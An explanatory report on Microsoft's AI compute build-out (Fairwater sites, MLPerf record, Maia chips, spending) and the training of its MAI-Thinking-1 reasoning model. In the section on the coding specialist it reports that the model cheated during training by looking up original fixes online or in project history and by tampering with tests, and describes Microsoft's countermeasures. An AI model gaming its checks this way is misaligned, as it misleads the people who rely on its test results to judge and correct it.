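In each training step, the GPUs process a batch of examples, calculate how the model's parameters should change, and combine their results. The GPUs have to stay in sync, so the slowest one sets the pace, according to *Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark* (azinheidarshenas, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Azure engineering blog. One faulty chip or congested cable can leave thousands of GPUs waiting.

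Fast links matter almost as much as fast chips. Nvidia's NVLink gives each GPU 1,800 gigabytes per second of bandwidth inside a rack, while Microsoft's network gives it 100 gigabytes per second between racks. Engineers therefore keep the most urgent traffic inside the rack. When several GPUs share the arithmetic for one layer of a model, they must swap results before any of them can start the next layer, so they need the faster link. GPUs that work on different examples can combine their results over the slower network while other calculations continue.

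This hardware needs a great deal of electricity and turns nearly all of it into heat. Racks this dense need liquid cooling because air can't carry the heat away quickly enough. Training also makes power demand uneven, because thousands of GPUs calculate and then wait at the same time, which can cause sharp swings on the local grid.

### The Fairwater sites

When Microsoft announced the Wisconsin site in September 2025, it planned three buildings totaling 1.2 million square feet on 315 acres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces 'world's most powerful' AI data center*. The buildings would hold "hundreds of thousands" of GB200 and newer GB300 GPUs. The plan has since grown to eleven buildings.

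Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) follows the construction through satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Epoch measures a site's size by its IT power, which is the electrical capacity for computing hardware alone. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of a single Nvidia H100.

| Buildings in operation | Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost |
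|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2026 | 369 MW | 446,000 | $14.0 billion |
| 1 and 2 | February 2027 (projected) | 737 MW | 889,000 | $27.9 billion |
| 1 to 11 | May 2028 (projected) | 2,263 MW | 4,528,000 | $85.7 billion |

The first building alone has about 30 times the capacity of the 15,000 H100s that Microsoft used for MAI-1-preview. Of the ten others, only the second is likely to open in time to help with the 2027 goal. Epoch assumes that the remaining nine, which will hold most of the site's capacity, will open about two years after the groundwork it saw in May 2026.

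The cost figures are much higher than the $3.3 billion in w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*. That amount most likely leaves out most of the chips, which are the expensive part of an AI data centre.

The Atlanta site shares the Wisconsin design. Microsoft calls it the second Fairwater, but it began operating first, in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes cooling that uses almost no water. Converge Digest reports that the building has two storeys and a single flat network that can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Stacking the racks on two floors shortens the cables between them, which reduces delays because even light takes a noticeable time to cross a very large cluster.

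To save money, Microsoft relied on Atlanta's dependable grid and did without backup generators. Windows Report's *Microsoft Announces Fairwater, Its AI Superfactory Located in Atlanta* says the company aims for 99.99% availability at the cost of 99.9%. That would mean about 53 minutes of lost power a year instead of nearly nine hours. Microsoft smooths out swings in power demand with software, on-site energy storage, and extra work for GPUs that would otherwise sit idle. By contrast, Epoch's satellite images show backup generators at the first Wisconsin building.

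### Training one model in two places

Microsoft wants to use the two sites as one machine. It has connected them with a dedicated network and plans to add other Fairwater sites to it. According to TechInformed, Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre for this network in a year, and Alistair Speirs, a general manager at Azure, called the result a "virtual supercomputer".

The distance between the two sites need not add much delay to training. They are roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and light in a fibre covers that in about 0.005 seconds. In a recent Azure test, one training step took 1.27 seconds. If the two sites worked on different examples and combined their results once per step, the delay each way would be less than 1% of the step time.

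They would also have to send about 810 gigabytes of results per step for a model with 405 billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. Sending that in 1.27 seconds takes about 640 gigabytes per second, which is as much as seven GPUs can send between racks. Dedicated fibre can handle that. Splitting a single layer of the model between the two cities would be far harder, because the GPUs would have to wait for each other many times in each step.

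Reliability is probably the bigger risk. If the link between the cities failed, both sites might have to stop or carry on separately for a while. But if Microsoft can train a model across linked sites, the size of any one site will matter less, and the company could start a very large training run before it finishes the Wisconsin buildings.

### The MLPerf record

Azure's test was part of MLPerf Training, a set of standard benchmarks that the industry group MLCommons runs for AI hardware and software. In the June 2026 results, Azure trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B model in just over seven minutes, the fastest result for that model. It used 8,192 GB200 GPUs in 128 racks, the largest cluster of its kind to appear in the benchmark.

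MLPerf measures how long a system takes to bring a given model to a fixed level of quality. At 1.27 seconds per step, seven minutes is about 330 steps, too few to build a frontier model. All entrants train the same model on the same data, so the test measures the quality of Azure's machines and networking, not the skill of Microsoft AI's researchers.

The cluster did well by that measure, with GPUs spending only about 20 milliseconds of each step, or 1.6%, waiting for the network between racks. azinheidarshenas also compared the full cluster with a smaller one of 7,168 GPUs, giving each GPU the same amount of work. A step took 1.273 seconds on the smaller cluster and 1.271 seconds on the larger one, so adding racks did not slow training down.

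However, the larger cluster had only a seventh more GPUs than the smaller one, so the comparison doesn't show whether the network would do as well with ten or twenty times as many. A GB200 GPU has roughly the peak performance of 2.5 H100s, so the test used less than 5% of the capacity Epoch estimates for the first Wisconsin building. Seven minutes is also too short to test how well the system recovers when chips fail, which happens regularly in a run that lasts weeks.

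### How Fairwater compares with rival sites

Epoch AI lists Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta among the AI data centres that have held the world record for computing capacity. It held the record briefly before others passed it, and the record has doubled about every seven months since August 2024.

The table combines the estimate for Wisconsin with Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November.

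| Site | IT power now | IT power when complete |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 MW | Less than 1,531 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | 369 MW | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

New Carlisle has almost three times the power of Fairwater Wisconsin. Atlanta was the fifth-largest site in July, behind Meta's 676 MW Prometheus. So even if Microsoft had joined its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites perfectly that month, they would have had at most about 1,045 MW combined, roughly the same as New Carlisle alone.

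Epoch says the true power is within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80% of the time. That means about 260 to 520 MW for Wisconsin and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, so Microsoft's site is almost certainly the smaller of the two today. It is much less certain that Microsoft's site will later rank first, because the gap between 2,263 and 1,925 MW is well within the margin of error, and either company could change its plans or finish late.

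Power is also an imperfect measure of computing capacity, because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch expects the Wisconsin site's power to grow about sixfold by 2028 and its computing capacity tenfold.

For the 2027 goal, the size of the largest training runs matters more than the ranking. In late 2025 Epoch AI projected that, on current trends, the largest run in two years' time could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. With two buildings open, Fairwater Wisconsin would have a little over a third of that. Microsoft could not match such a run there in 2027, even if it used the whole site to train a single model. It would have to combine several sites or get similar results from less computing. Rivals face the same difficulty to some extent, but those that already have a gigawatt at one site are closer to the scale needed.

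### The Maia chips

Microsoft also designs its own accelerator. Microsoft's *Maia 200* introduced the current version in January 2026. Microsoft built it for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture* (Dighe and Levin, 2026) calls it Microsoft's first chip and system "optimized specifically for AI inference".

Maia 200's design suits running finished models. When a model writes an answer, the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory, so memory often limits its speed more than arithmetic does. Maia 200 has 216 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at 7 terabytes per second, and 272 megabytes of even faster memory on the chip itself. It does most of its arithmetic with 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, which are precise enough to run many finished models, but pre-training usually needs more precision for at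 least some calculations.

However, Maia 200 does help with part of training. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt each task many times, which is a form of inference and can take up much of the total computing. Microsoft said its Superintelligence team would use Maia 200 for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training data. But it has not presented Maia 200 as a chip for pre-training, so it still needs GPUs from Nvidia or another supplier to make a base model. Google has an advantage here because it trains its Gemini models on its own chips.

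Microsoft claims that Maia 200 offers 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its fleet, which it did not name. If the figure is right, the same work would cost about 23% less. In June 2026 Suleyman announced a further 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt when Maia 200 runs MAI models, because Microsoft designs the chip and the models together. That would mean about 29% less electricity for the same work. He did not state the baseline, but it was probably Nvidia's GB200, because he had just mentioned tests of MAI-Thinking-1 on Maia 200 against the GB200.

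One of Maia's two gains is measured per dollar and the other per watt, so they can't be multiplied into a single 82% improvement. Both figures come from Microsoft, which wants customers to use the chip.

By July the chip was running both OpenAI's models and MAI models. In October Microsoft announced a successor, Maia 300, which is also an inference chip. Microsoft expects a rack of 96 Maia 300 chips to process about seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 system (Deutscher, 2026, *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*). Microsoft also said Maia 300 would process 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems", but InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reported that practitioners have questioned this claim.

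Microsoft plans to install several gigawatts of Maia hardware from 2027 and make it the main inference system for its own products. This could help the 2027 goal indirectly by freeing Nvidia GPUs for training, though Microsoft could just as easily rent them to customers.

### Record spending and a continuing shortage

Microsoft's capital spending rose from $34.9 billion in the September 2025 quarter to $41 billion in the June 2026 quarter and $45.2 billion in the September 2026 quarter. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion for the last of these quarters, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Amy Hood blamed the shortfall on delays in capacity that other companies were supposed to deliver. She also lowered her July estimate of calendar 2026 spending from roughly $175 billion to about $170 billion.

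A larger share of Microsoft's capital spending now goes to chips. In the September 2025 quarter, about half went to CPUs and GPUs. A year later, about three-quarters went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. That is an increase from about $17 billion to $34 billion, partly because memory and storage became more expensive. The share also rose partly because an accounting change in July removed some long building leases from the capital spending figures.

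Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in the June quarter. Parekh (2026), in *‘Business as Usual’ in AI. Microsoft, Oracle & SpaceX. ARD #161*, relayed a Bloomberg report that Microsoft has about 12 gigawatts of data centres today and plans more than 38 by 2032. These figures include leased data centres but not the capacity Microsoft rents from specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave. They cover all of its cloud business, much of which is unrelated to training AI.

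Even so, Microsoft has been short of capacity throughout. In mid-2025 Hood expected the shortage to ease during the financial year that began that July. By October she had changed her mind, saying "We know we're behind" (Directions on Microsoft, 2025), and Microsoft planned to increase its AI capacity by 80% over the year. A year later she told analysts, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

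Microsoft's earlier caution may be partly to blame. The research firm SemiAnalysis has described a "Big Pause" in Microsoft's data-centre expansion, followed by a "spectacular return". Data centres take years to build, so Microsoft could not quickly make up for the pause by spending more.

The shortage will probably last well into 2027. Foley (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, expects it to continue for the foreseeable future. Some of the GPU capacity that Microsoft arranged to rent from other companies will not arrive until the first half of 2027. But in the year to June 2026, Microsoft nearly halved the time it takes to put newly arrived GPUs to use in its largest regions. It has also received its first GPUs from Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin.

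### Who gets the machines?

When capacity is short, Microsoft AI's training runs use GPUs that could be earning Microsoft money right away. Hood said in July that Azure "quickly monetized" any extra capacity it found during the quarter. Training brings in no revenue until the model is ready, and the model may earn little even then.

OpenAI has the largest claim on the machines, through its commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Epoch lists both OpenAI and Microsoft as likely users of the Wisconsin site. Anthropic's claim has grown too. According to Herrera, it has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing between November 2026 and May 2033, even if it doesn't use all the capacity. That is nearly $7 billion a year, or about 5% of Azure's revenue at its current rate. Anthropic also needs some of Microsoft's best chips, because its Claude models run on Azure's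 GB300 GPUs, as Mujtaba (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GB300 Now Powers Anthropic's Claude Models on Microsoft Azure*.

Microsoft is therefore supplying computing power to two of the companies it hopes to catch. It can't simply take the machines back, because it has signed contracts and needs the income to help pay for its data centres.

Copilot and the rest of Azure also need GPUs. In October 2025, Hood said that Microsoft 365 Copilot, security products and GitHub were getting priority and that Azure's customers were bearing most of the shortage, according to StatementDog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. The balance may have shifted a little by the September 2026 quarter, when Microsoft gave Foundry's customers more capacity. This helped the service's revenue more than triple from a year earlier.

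Nadella has defended setting some capacity aside. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* reported that he said in October 2025 that Microsoft turns down some business and has to fund its own research and models because "in the long run that's what's going to differentiate us". Hood describes Azure's infrastructure as "pretty fungible", meaning Microsoft can move it from one use to another. That is truer of inference than of pre-training, because Microsoft can spread Copilot requests over whatever GPUs are free, but a big training run needs thousands of well-connected GPUs in one block for weeks.

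Microsoft has not disclosed what share of its capacity goes to Microsoft AI, how many GB200s the team has, or how much of Fairwater it can use. TechInformed lists the Superintelligence team, OpenAI and Copilot among the users of the Fairwater network. Microsoft AI reportedly had access to a GB200 cluster of undisclosed size by August 2025. On its July 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said computing for research was one reason its operating expenses were rising, but it grouped that cost with the cost of staff and data.

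A rough calculation suggests that a small share of Fairwater would be enough to train a model like MAI-Thinking-1. Pre-training the model behind MAI-Thinking-1 took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch puts the peak speed of the first Wisconsin building at 8.82 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. At 30% of that speed, the same pre-training would take less than seven hours using the whole building, or under three days using a tenth of it. Real training would take longer, since developers do some of it at higher precision and also need machines for experiments, failed runs and post-training. Still, Microsoft has enough hardware to train models much larger than MAI-Thinking-1 if it gives Suleyman's team a substantial part of one site for a few months.

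In October, Suleyman told employees that Microsoft had trained its newest base model, MAI-Base-2, with a quarter of the computing OpenAI used for a comparable model, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Six months earlier, he had admitted that his team could not yet build the largest models. He presented the lower computing use as a sign of efficiency, which it may well be, but his team also has to be efficient because it cannot get as many GPUs as OpenAI.

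Microsoft's latest stated goal would also require less computing. On the October earnings call, it said it intends its models to approach the abilities of the leading models within three to six months of their release, at a fraction of the training cost. A company that follows a few months behind can avoid some of its rivals' failed experiments and use newer chips. That makes it easier to justify giving most of the machines to paying customers, but a model that arrives three to six months late would not match the best models available at the time.

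## How was Microsoft's first reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, built?

Microsoft AI trained a base model, MAI-Base-1, from scratch and without copying another company's model. It then used reinforcement learning to teach that model to reason before answering. The result, MAI-Thinking-1, came out in June 2026. On many tests it was roughly as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's mid-range model, but it was behind the best models of the time.

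Most of the details come from the technical report Microsoft AI published with the model. Bouchard (2026), in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?*, rated it the most transparent report from a major AI laboratory so far that year. The report describes several experiments and training runs that went wrong, which makes it more credible. But Microsoft ran or commissioned the tests of the finished model and chose which ones to publish.

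### The base model

MAI-Base-1 has 962 billion parameters, which Microsoft rounds to 1 trillion, and uses 34.7 billion of them for each token. Each of its 78 layers has an attention step, which lets the model draw on other tokens in the text, followed by a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The layers alternate between two kinds of feed-forward block. A dense block uses all of its parameters for every token, while an expert block contains 512 experts and uses eight of them for each token.

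To reduce the computation needed for long texts, five of every six attention steps cover only the latest 512 tokens, and the sixth covers the whole text. The model's experts sit on different GPUs, so the system has to send each token's data to the right ones and collect the results. Microsoft AI spread each set of 512 experts over 64 GPUs in one rack, eight to a GPU, so that this traffic used the rack's fast internal links. It also compressed each token's data from 6,656 numbers to 3,072 before sending it.

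The training had three phases:

| Phase | Tokens | Longest text, in tokens | GB200 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Mid-training, part 1 | 3.4 trillion | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| Mid-training, part 2 | 150 billion | 262,144 | 4,096 |

Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller, better selection of the same data. To prepare the model for learning to reason, Microsoft AI raised the share of science and mathematics to 35% and set code at 55%. It left the longest texts until last because training on them is much less efficient, and small experiments had shown that a model adapts to them quickly.

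Microsoft did most of the training in Phoenix, Arizona, not at a Fairwater site. Lockwood estimates from Microsoft's figures for lost time that pre-training took 510 hours, or about three weeks. Of those, 459 hours were productive, which comes to 3.76 million GPU-hours on 8,192 GPUs. A separate calculation gives a similar time of about 430 hours. It divides an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the GPUs' combined speed, with each GPU running at about 20% of its 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

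### What the model read

Code made up 54.6% of the pre-training tokens, science and engineering 15.8%, general web text 14.9% and mathematics 5.4%. Good mathematical text is scarce, so the model trained on each piece about five times on average. General web text is so plentiful that training used only about half of what Microsoft had collected.

Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pre-training. It tried to remove such text from the web pages it collected, using a detection model and manual checks of suspicious sites. It also avoided ready-made training datasets and blocked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, partly because copies of test questions circulate there.

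The company also did not distil from other companies' models, a change from its earlier practice. Microsoft's small Phi models learned partly from OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to *Microsoft Strikes Out on Its Own*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* argues that a model trained to imitate another is tied to its teacher's design choices and struggles to adapt to new situations. That is plausible, but Microsoft did not train a distilled version for comparison, so its results don't show whether avoiding distillation made the model better.

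Under this policy, MAI-Thinking-1 did not learn by imitating another company's answers, but Microsoft AI distils from its own models and used other companies' models to choose the training data. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models helped to find near-duplicates and to judge the quality of web pages about code. When a language model cleaned up a page, it could keep or remove passages but not write new ones. The rules were looser after pre-training. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Data Summary* confirms that the company used synthetic data in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Language models wrote many of the practice tasks, and Microsoft does not name those models.

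Microsoft overstated how much of its data was licensed when it said on launch day, as quoted by Willison, that it had trained the model on "clean and commercially licensed data". The Decoder's *Microsoft trained its MAI models on unlicensed web data* pointed out that the technical report lists Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, among the sources. Common Crawl does not own those pages and cannot license them. Microsoft also crawled about 1.2 trillion pages itself. Its crawler obeys websites that ask not to be crawled, but that does not give Microsoft a licence to the pages it does crawl. Only 3.1% of the training tokens came from books and journals, which Microsoft acquired from publishers and other providers.

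By 12 August the announcement described the data as "clean, traceable and enterprise-grade" and no longer mentioned licences. This wording is safer, but outsiders cannot trace the data either, because Microsoft keeps the full list of datasets and suppliers secret. The cut-off date is also unclear, because Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives July 2025, while the technical report lists web pages up to September 2025 and books up to March 2026.

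### The scaling ladder

Microsoft AI could not test every idea on a full-sized model, so it built what it calls a scaling ladder. This is a series of models with the same proportions and increasing size, from 12 layers and 365 million active parameters to 78 layers and 35.6 billion. Many changes that help a small model do little for a large one, so researchers tested each change at several sizes against models trained with the existing recipe. If the change kept helping as the models grew, they adopted it and built the next ladder on the new recipe.

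Microsoft AI compared the models by their loss. At each point in a test text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Microsoft AI combined the results from nearly 40 sets of test texts and gave code half of the total weight. Measuring loss takes much less computation than having a model write out answers, and it works even for a small base model that can't yet follow the format of an exam question.

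A slightly lower loss is hard to interpret, so Microsoft AI converts it into compute. It first fits a curve, called a scaling law, to the results of the old recipe:

L = A·C^(−α) + E

Here L is the loss and C is the compute used for training, usually measured in operations. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the company used. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it falls.

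The researchers then work out how much compute the old recipe would need to match the new one's loss. They divide that by the compute the new recipe used and call the result the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the old recipe would need 30% more compute.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1, and that with equal compute the old recipe leaves a reducible loss of 0.50 and the new one 0.49. The old recipe would have to multiply its compute by:

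(0.50 ÷ 0.49)^(1/0.1) = (0.50 ÷ 0.49)^10 ≈ 1.22

A 2% cut in reducible loss is therefore worth 22% more compute. This figure depends heavily on the fitted curve. If α were 0.05, the same cut would be worth about 50% more compute. If the estimate of E were too low by 0.1, the reducible losses would be 0.40 and 0.39, and the gain would be about 29% with the original α. Efficiency gains are a good way to rank ideas, but their exact size is uncertain, particularly when researchers extend a curve from small models to much larger ones.

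### How hardware decided the design

Many developers put experts in every layer. Microsoft AI compared that layout with its own alternating one, keeping the ratio of total to active parameters similar. The layout with experts in every layer had an efficiency gain of 0.94 when measured by operations, slightly worse than the alternating layout, and only 0.73 when measured by training time. The alternating layout could therefore reach the same loss in 27% less training time.

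A variant with a shared expert, which processes every token, scored 1.03 by operations, slightly better than the alternating layout. But it scored only 0.82 by time, and Microsoft rejected it. It was probably slower because each expert layer requires the GPUs to exchange data, and the alternating layout has half as many expert layers.

These results are specific to Microsoft's chips and software, and they come from models with no more than 30 layers. Microsoft AI normally measures compute in operations rather than time, because a layout runs faster when engineers have spent longer tuning it. But the company had to train the model on the machines it had, so it was sensible to choose the layout based on time.

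Microsoft made a similar compromise on the number of experts, choosing 512 to balance quality against the efficiency of training and running the model. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave an efficiency gain of about 1.19 and 1,024 gave about 1.35.

The full recipe went through five major versions. Microsoft estimates that the second version would have needed 69% more compute to match the fifth. The fourth version already had all of that efficiency gain, and the fifth mainly made the model bigger.

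### When small models gave the wrong answer

The ladder is only useful if results from small models hold for large ones, and in one case they did not. While working on an earlier model, Microsoft AI compared a science-heavy data mixture with a code-heavy one. In small models, the science-heavy mixture did better on a test of scientific text. Microsoft AI then trained two models with 23 billion active parameters, one on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens each. The science-heavy model led at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through, even on science.

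The researchers traced this to two sources of good but repetitive scientific text, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. A small model could learn a lot from them, but a large one probably exhausted them and needed more variety. Afterwards the team compared mixtures across a range of model sizes instead of at just one. In the final checks for MAI-Base-1, the best mixture no longer changed with scale.

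Microsoft AI measured how well the finished base model predicted unseen code, science, mathematics, and questions and answers. The model beat the base models of DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, which have similar numbers of active parameters, on all four. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has about 1.4 times as many active parameters, beat it on all four. Most companies' APIs do not give the probabilities needed for this test, so Microsoft could test only models with downloadable weights. That left out the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

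### Learning to reason

After mid-training, the model could continue a text but had no training examples of step-by-step reasoning. Bouchard notes that a developer who distils starts with such examples from a stronger model, so the new model's first attempts are better and its training is less likely to collapse. Microsoft AI instead instructed its model to think before answering and rewarded it for correct answers.

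For each problem, the model first writes 16 attempts. If none is right, or more than 12 are, the system drops the problem, because a group of attempts with nearly the same result teaches the model little. Otherwise the model goes on to a full group of 128. The system gives each attempt a reward and compares it with the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 32 of the 128 attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. If only 10% of the attempts were right, each right one would have an advantage of +3, so the model learns most from rare successes. Microsoft AI adapted this method from GRPO, which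 DeepSeek published in 2024.

Microsoft also adjusted the rewards in two ways. The model earned a bonus for reasoning in English, because stray foreign words tended to appear as training became unstable. It lost points for length, but mainly on easy problems:

penalty = 0.25 × share of attempts that are right × length ÷ maximum length

An attempt that used half of the maximum length would incur a penalty of 0.10 on a problem the model solved 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solved 10% of the time. This discourages rambling on easy problems while leaving room for long reasoning on hard ones. Microsoft raised the maximum length from 8,000 tokens to 128,000 during training and removed the penalty at the last stage.

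Keeping such a long run stable was the hardest part. A model that becomes too predictable stops finding new approaches, while one that becomes too random gives incoherent answers. The training software measured this randomness at every step and adjusted a limit on how quickly training could raise the probability of unlikely tokens. It loosened the limit when randomness was too low and tightened it when randomness was too high. It also capped extreme changes, which had sometimes ruined a run.

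Some early runs collapsed anyway. Microsoft AI then collected about a million successful pieces of reasoning from the failed run, trained a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them, and continued from there. It also used this method, which it calls self-distillation, to carry progress over to each new version of the base model without starting again.

The technical report shows how the model's reasoning changed. One competition problem asks for the sum of three possible values of a number. An early version guessed some of them from numbers in the question. A later version worked out four candidates, 8, 32, 200 and 512, then checked each one and rejected 512 because it broke a condition in the problem. The remaining three add up to 240, the correct answer.

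Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, 4,096 to generate the model's attempts at tasks and 768 to update the model.

### Three specialists

Microsoft AI ran this process separately for three specialist models, so that its researchers could work on them in parallel.

The science specialist was trained on more than 5 million problems, mainly in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and on 160,000 programming puzzles. Microsoft took many of the problems from textbooks and academic papers. Software compared the model's answers with the known ones or ran its programs on test cases, and an AI judge helped when two differently written answers might be equivalent. A mistake in the answer key would reward bad reasoning, so Microsoft also checked problems that its strongest solver usually got "wrong". A judge was shown the solver's usual answer and the official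 one in random order, and Microsoft dropped the problem if the judge preferred the solver's.

The second specialist learned to do longer tasks with tools, especially fixing software. Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests (proposed code changes) from public GitHub projects. It kept 4.87 million that included tests and were linked to a description of the problem, and turned 265,617 of them into reliable exercises. The model received the old code and the description, and had to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. It also practised on 130,000 invented tasks in simulated business systems, such as travel booking.

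The model sometimes cheated on the software exercises by looking for the original fix online or in the project's saved history, or by tampering with the tests. Microsoft AI restricted internet access, deleted the later history and restored the test files before grading, but acknowledges that some kinds of tampering are still hard to prevent. There is reason for caution about coding benchmarks too, because many use the same kind of task. SWE-Bench, one of the best known, once had the same weakness in its saved histories.

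The helpfulness and safety specialist needed different rewards because its tasks often had no single right answer. Microsoft trained a version of MAI-Base-1 to predict which answers people would prefer, and combined that model's scores with those from AI judges and simple checks, such as whether an answer kept to a word limit. An answer that broke the safety rules got the lowest possible reward regardless of its other scores, because if Microsoft had just added the scores together, a well-written but dangerous answer might have received a higher reward than a safe one. On factual questions, a confident wrong answer got the worst score, while admitting ignorance got a neutral one.

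### Merging them into one model

To combine the specialists, Microsoft AI collected examples of their work and trained a single model on them. This is distillation, but from Microsoft's own models. Science and coding supplied 56% of the examples, tool use 11%, and helpfulness and safety 33%. Because reasoning about science takes so many words, science and coding made up 89% of the tokens, and helpfulness and safety only 2%. Microsoft found that this small share did not weaken the model's helpfulness or safety.

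A short final round of reinforcement learning improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. The researchers kept some science and coding problems in this round, because without them the model slowly got worse at difficult reasoning.

### Results at launch

The scores in the table are percentages from the technical report. Microsoft took the other companies' results from their own publications, and a dash means Microsoft listed no score.

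| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | — |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | 52.8 | — | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software tasks) | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | — |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

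Microsoft AI used the SWE-Bench Pro result to describe its model as "toe-to-toe" with Opus 4.6. The two were effectively tied on that test, where the 0.6-point gap is only about four of the 731 tasks. But MAI-Thinking-1 was more than 7 points behind on SWE-Bench Verified, a similar test with 500 tasks. Together, the results put it below Opus 4.6 at software work.

The AIME result is impressive for a model that learned to reason without borrowed examples, but it is weak evidence of how the model compares with its rivals. The contest has 30 questions a year, so the 1.4-point lead over Sonnet 4.6 is less than half a question. Several models score above 95%, which means the test is too easy to separate them.

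The model's weakest result was on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI says it had not trained the model on this kind of task, so the score reflects how well the model's other skills carried over. Bouchard expects specific training to raise the score sharply, which is likely. But customers also give models tasks they weren't trained for, and the low score is evidence of how this model handles them.

Microsoft ran Sonnet 4.6 itself on 14 other tests. MAI-Thinking-1 did much better on one test of following precise instructions, with 69% against 50%, but worse on long texts, tool use and medical questions. Most of the other results were close. Microsoft also disclosed that it had decided not to prioritise a test of finding and copying passages in very long texts. MAI-Thinking-1 scored 60% on it, while the best model scored 95%. A much smaller model's score rose above 90% after training on just 1,000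 similar examples, so Microsoft concluded that the test was too easy to train for.

### The blind comparison with Claude

Microsoft AI also hired the data company Surge AI to have people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The study used 1,276 tasks in English, 30% of them conversations with more than one turn. Experts wrote some of the tasks, and others came from consumer Copilot logs. The tasks included answering questions, brainstorming, writing and summarising. Microsoft left out tasks that needed a coding environment, images or outside tools.

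For each task, a rater first checked both answers for accuracy, completeness, conciseness, style, and how well they followed the instructions. The rater then gave an overall preference on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to +1.5, where positive numbers mean the rater preferred MAI-Thinking-1.

| Opponent | Won | Tied | Lost | Average preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49% | 6% | 45% | +0.07 ± 0.06 |
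| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 5% | 52% | −0.07 ± 0.06 |

Microsoft AI says raters preferred its model to Sonnet 4.6, but Bouchard more accurately calls the result basically a tie. The percentages correspond to about 625 wins and 574 losses. If the models were equal, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in seven. The loss to Opus 4.6 is much clearer, since chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in a thousand.

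MAI-Thinking-1 did better than Sonnet 4.6 on conciseness and style, and the two were about equal on accuracy, completeness and following instructions. Microsoft had trained its model's style partly on Copilot conversations, and some of the test tasks also came from Copilot, which probably gave the model a small advantage. The study doesn't cover agentic coding, which many businesses buy Claude for.

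### How far behind was it in June 2026?

Microsoft AI described MAI-Thinking-1 as one of the strongest models "in its weight class", meaning among models of similar size. That seems generous given its own figures. The technical report lists scores for both MAI-Thinking-1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on seven tests, and Kimi K2.6 did better on all of them, scoring 58.6% on SWE-Bench Pro and 66.7% on Terminal-Bench. Kimi K2, an earlier model in the same series, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, making it almost the same size as MAI-Thinking-1. By August, Microsoft was claiming state-of-the-art performance for the model's weight class in mathematics, knowledge and coding, which is even harder to reconcile with those scores.

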